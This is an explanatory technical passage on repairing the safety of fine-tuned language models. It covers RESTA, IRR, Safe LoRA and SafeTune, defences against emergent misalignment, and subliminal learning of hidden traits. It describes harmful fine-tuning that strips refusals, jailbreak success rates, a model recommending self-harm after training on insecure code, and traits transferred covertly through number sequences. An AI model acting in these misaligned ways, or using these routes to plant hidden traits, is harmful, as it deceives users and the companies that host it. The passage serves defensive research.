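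A developer who knows which direction in weight space makes a model safer can move the fine-tuned model that way without undoing the rest of its training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call this method RESTA. To find the direction, they deliberately damage a copy of the released model by training it on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers. If w_harm denotes the damaged weights, the safety vector is w0 − w_harm, and the repaired model is

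w1 + γ(w0 − w_harm)

where γ sets the strength of the repair. They used γ = 0.5 throughout.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics. Some runs trained an adapter and others trained all the weights. They also tried applying DARE to each delta, with a drop rate of 0.3, before adding the safety vector. The table gives the average score on the new tasks and the average percentage of harmful answers on CatQA, their set of 550 harmful questions.

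| Model | Adapter: harmful answers | Adapter: task score | All weights: harmful answers | All weights: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.2 | 43.7 | 2.2 | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.6 | 47.7 | 22.2 | 49.7 |
| DARE only | 31.5 | 47.2 | 22.0 | 49.3 |
| RESTA | 13.2 | 47.0 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| RESTA with DARE | 12.2 | 46.7 | 4.3 | 49.7 |

The safety vector removed most of the damage with little loss of performance on the new tasks. These results overstate how well it works, because the 100 questions used to build it came from CatQA itself, but the vector also worked on questions about other topics. On one such set, training all the weights had raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 10.6%, and RESTA brought it back to 1.5%.

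Adding DARE to RESTA made little difference. Averaged over four sets of harmful questions, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 8.0% to 6.9% for adapters and raised it from 2.4% to 2.5% for models with all weights trained. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that dropping entries of the delta leaves fewer of them to oppose the safety vector. But DARE also rescales the remaining entries, which keeps the average opposition the same.

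### Removing the entries that conflict with safety

RESTA changes every weight, including those that matter most to the new task. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, propose a more selective repair called IRR ("identify, remove, and recalibrate"). IRR treats a delta entry as unsafe if its sign is opposite to that of the safety vector and the weight is among the most important for refusals, as measured by Fisher information on harmful questions that the released model refuses. It resets the unsafe entries to zero, which returns those weights to w0. It then adjusts the remaining entries to preserve performance on the new task, using the same Hessian formula as Model Tailor.

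Suppose the four-weight delta (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has the safety vector (−0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The two vectors differ in sign only at the first weight. If that weight is important for refusals, IRR sets its delta to zero, which gives (0, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) before recalibration and reduces the delta's length from 0.55 to 0.37. RESTA with γ = 0.5 adds half the safety vector, which gives (0.2, −0.4, 0.3, 0.2) and increases the length to 0.57. A repair can therefore make a model safer while moving it slightly further from w0.

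Wu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared the repairs on direct harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. These are the percentages of harmful answers, along with the scores on GSM8K and HumanEval:

| Method | Maths model: direct | Maths model: jailbreaks | GSM8K | Code model: direct | Code model: jailbreaks | HumanEval |
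|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 19.9 | 64.8 | 43.1 | 30.0 | 72.6 | 19.0 |
| RESTA | 0.7 | 23.0 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 21.4 | 14.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 0.1 | 17.1 | 22.6 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| IRR | 0.4 | 20.4 | 42.9 | 1.0 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The released model gave harmful answers to about 0.1% of the direct requests and 17% of the jailbreaks. IRR came close to both figures and kept almost all of the new skill. RESTA was nearly as safe but lost a fifth of the coding score. On a third model, fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, RESTA gave harmful answers to 11.1% of the jailbreaks, compared with 14.7% for IRR, but again lost more of the new skill.

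Safe LoRA, an older method, projects the weight changes from fine-tuning onto directions associated with safety. Its task scores are close to those Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for the released Llama 2, which were 22.7 on GSM8K and 11.6 on HumanEval. Safe LoRA therefore seems to have restored safety here by removing nearly everything the model had learned in fine-tuning.

Both of IRR's conditions for removing entries mattered. Removing entries at random, or by importance without regard to sign, reduced task performance much more for the same gain in safety. Skipping the recalibration did only minor harm.

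### The repairs under a common test

SafeTune is less favourable to RESTA. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations, then tuned three repairs separately. Task arithmetic here means adding a safety vector to the whole model. SafeMerge changes only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have weakened safety.

| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical exam questions |
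|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| RESTA | 60.0 | 76.5 | 46.5 |
| SafeMerge | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

RESTA barely improved refusals on one test, worsened them on the other and lowered medical accuracy by four points. The library's usual safety vector comes from training the released model further on human preferences, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues get theirs by subtracting a deliberately damaged model. If SafeTune's version of RESTA uses the library's vector, that difference could explain much of the poor result. The library also includes averaging, but Seth and colleagues report no separate score for it, and they do not list IRR among their methods. Their comparison therefore does not show which of the three repairs is best.

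The strength of a repair matters a lot. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength reduced refusals to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, which is below random guessing on four-option questions. Repairs can also make a model refuse more often than the released version. After Llama-3.1-8B had learned mathematics, task arithmetic raised its refusal rate from 77.5% to 96.7%, well above the released model's 80.3%. Averaging with w0 probably wouldn't do that, since it moves the model back towards its original behaviour.

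Methods that needed more training often restored more refusals. After fine-tuning on code, the smaller Llama model refused 13.6% of harmful requests. Task arithmetic raised this to 68.0%, repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint gave 89.0%, and training the finished model against harmful answers gave 99.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a high refusal rate does not show that a model still answers harmless questions.

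### Preventing broad misalignment during training

The experiments so far used harmless data. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend self-harm in reply to an everyday question. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a customer's dataset may cause this even if it looks like ordinary advice.

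Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested ways to prevent this during training. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, then asked the model general questions. They compared these defences:

- a KL penalty on the model's outputs for the training text;
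- a penalty on the L2 distance between the old and new internal signals;
- persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal signals during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way;
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the behaviour becomes attached to that instruction;
- mixing in ordinary instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the training data, chosen either at random or for their likely effect on safety.

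The table averages results over the four datasets. The last column shows how much of the narrow bad behaviour the model still learned. Kaczér and colleagues treat a high figure in this column as good, because a defence that blocks this behaviour may also block legitimate but unusual training.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
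|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on internal signals | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random instructions | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected instructions | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by over 90% and kept the answers coherent. But it nearly halved the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach, and it kept the model from learning an artificial algebra task that swaps the meanings of the four arithmetic symbols. On the three versions with swapped symbols, the model scored 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning but between 0% and 1% with the KL penalty, the same as before training.

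Some conflict is unavoidable, because the original model gives a low probability to every correct answer on this task. A complete failure is still surprising at a penalty strength of 0.1. Suppose the original model is certain of a wrong answer, and the new model gives the right one a probability q and the wrong one 1 − q. With forward KL, the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

−ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

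The minimum is at q = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the model should still learn the task. The penalty's weight may have been greater than 0.1 in practice, for instance if the code summed the penalty over all the tokens but averaged the ordinary loss.

The KL penalty did not hinder learning on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty. The algebra result therefore suggests a problem with tasks that contradict what the model already does, rather than with unfamiliar tasks in general.

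Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected safety data. They compare the loss on each candidate answer under the aligned model with its average loss under several deliberately misaligned models:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss)/(aligned loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with very low aligned losses from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on them works against the misaligned direction. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

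This method suppressed broad misalignment as well as the KL penalty did, without preventing the model from learning the narrow behaviour or the swapped symbols. To make the test fair, the data was chosen using misaligned models trained on the other three fields. However, the method left ten times as many incoherent answers as the KL penalty, and most of the scores come from single runs. It changes which solution fits all the training data and has no direct effect on distance.

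### When a penalty strengthens a hidden trait

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that do not mention the trait. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats generates sequences of random-looking numbers. A student model, which starts from the same weights but does not get the instruction, then learns to continue those sequences. When the student is later asked for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

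Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that restraining fine-tuning can strengthen such a side effect instead of preventing it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 of the teacher's sequences. A student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, while one with a rank-1 adapter, the most restricted kind, did so 87% of the time.

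They then added L1 or L2 penalties, which again pull the model towards w0, to large adapters trained on 10,000 sequences.

| Adapter | Penalty | "Cat" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 62 |
| Rank 128 | None | 0 |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 80 |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 78 |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 71 |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 79 |

With either penalty, a large adapter acquired the trait at least as strongly as a small adapter trained without a penalty. Using more distinct number sequences had a similar effect, and with 500,000 of them, even fully fine-tuned students acquired the preference strongly.

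Feng and colleagues suggest that restraining the weight changes favours simple solutions, and that learning a preference for cats is a simple change. The teacher's instruction slightly affected all of its numbers, so one small shift towards the teacher's state helps the student predict every sequence a little better, which is simpler than memorising the sequences one by one.

A distance penalty discourages memorising. Suppose 100 training examples each need an output to rise by 1. If changing one shared weight by 1 does this for all of them, the change has a squared length of 1. If each example needs a separate weight changed by 1, the squared length is 100. The penalty favours the shared change, whether it represents a useful rule or an unwanted trait.

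The structure of the students' deltas fits this account. The L2 penalty concentrated the rank-256 delta in one or two directions per weight matrix. With only the strongest direction in each matrix kept, 82% of answers were still "cat".

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strength that gave the most transfer, so their figures show possible rather than typical transfer. When they instead chose learning rates by the loss on unseen number sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. Most comparisons use only one to three training runs, and the traits are mainly simple preferences. A more complex trait, answering in French when a question contains a woman's name, transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 rather than rank 1.

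The penalties also had much less effect when all the weights were trained. In a related experiment, a teacher with a hidden preference for Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed answers that revealed the preference. An L2 penalty raised the preference from 26% to 52% in students with a rank-256 adapter, but L2-SP raised it only from 14% to 21% in students whose weights were all trained.

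Output penalties can strengthen a hidden trait too. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, selected to favour a love of owls without mentioning it. The training method's β setting controls how strongly it keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased transfer of the trait, but raising it further to 0.64 undid some or all of the increase.

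The KL penalty works better against emergent misalignment than against a love of cats learned from number sequences because the training data differ. The original model would rarely write harmful advice, so a penalty computed on that advice directly opposes the unwanted behaviour. A love of cats barely changes the probabilities of number sequences, so a penalty computed on them does little to oppose it.

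### What closeness preserves and what it leaves open

Staying close to w0 preserves what the released model already does, whether good or bad. Before fine-tuning, the loan-assessment model in one of SafeTune's case studies refused only 8.3% of prompts that tried to make it break fair-lending rules, and afterwards it refused none. Restoring w0 exactly would bring the refusal rate back only to 8.3%, and the model would cite characteristics such as sex or religion in two thirds of its answers, as it did originally.

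Limiting how far a model's weights can move also does not determine which new trait the model learns within that limit. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work which found that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned only in the trained field. If so, a penalty on distance alone would favour general misalignment, the more dangerous outcome, unless the penalty were strong enough to prevent both.

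Testing data with one training method doesn't show that it is safe to use with another. For example, a company might train all of a model's weights on the cat-loving model's number sequences and judge them harmless, but a customer who trained a rank-1 adapter on the same sequences could still end up with a model that loves cats.
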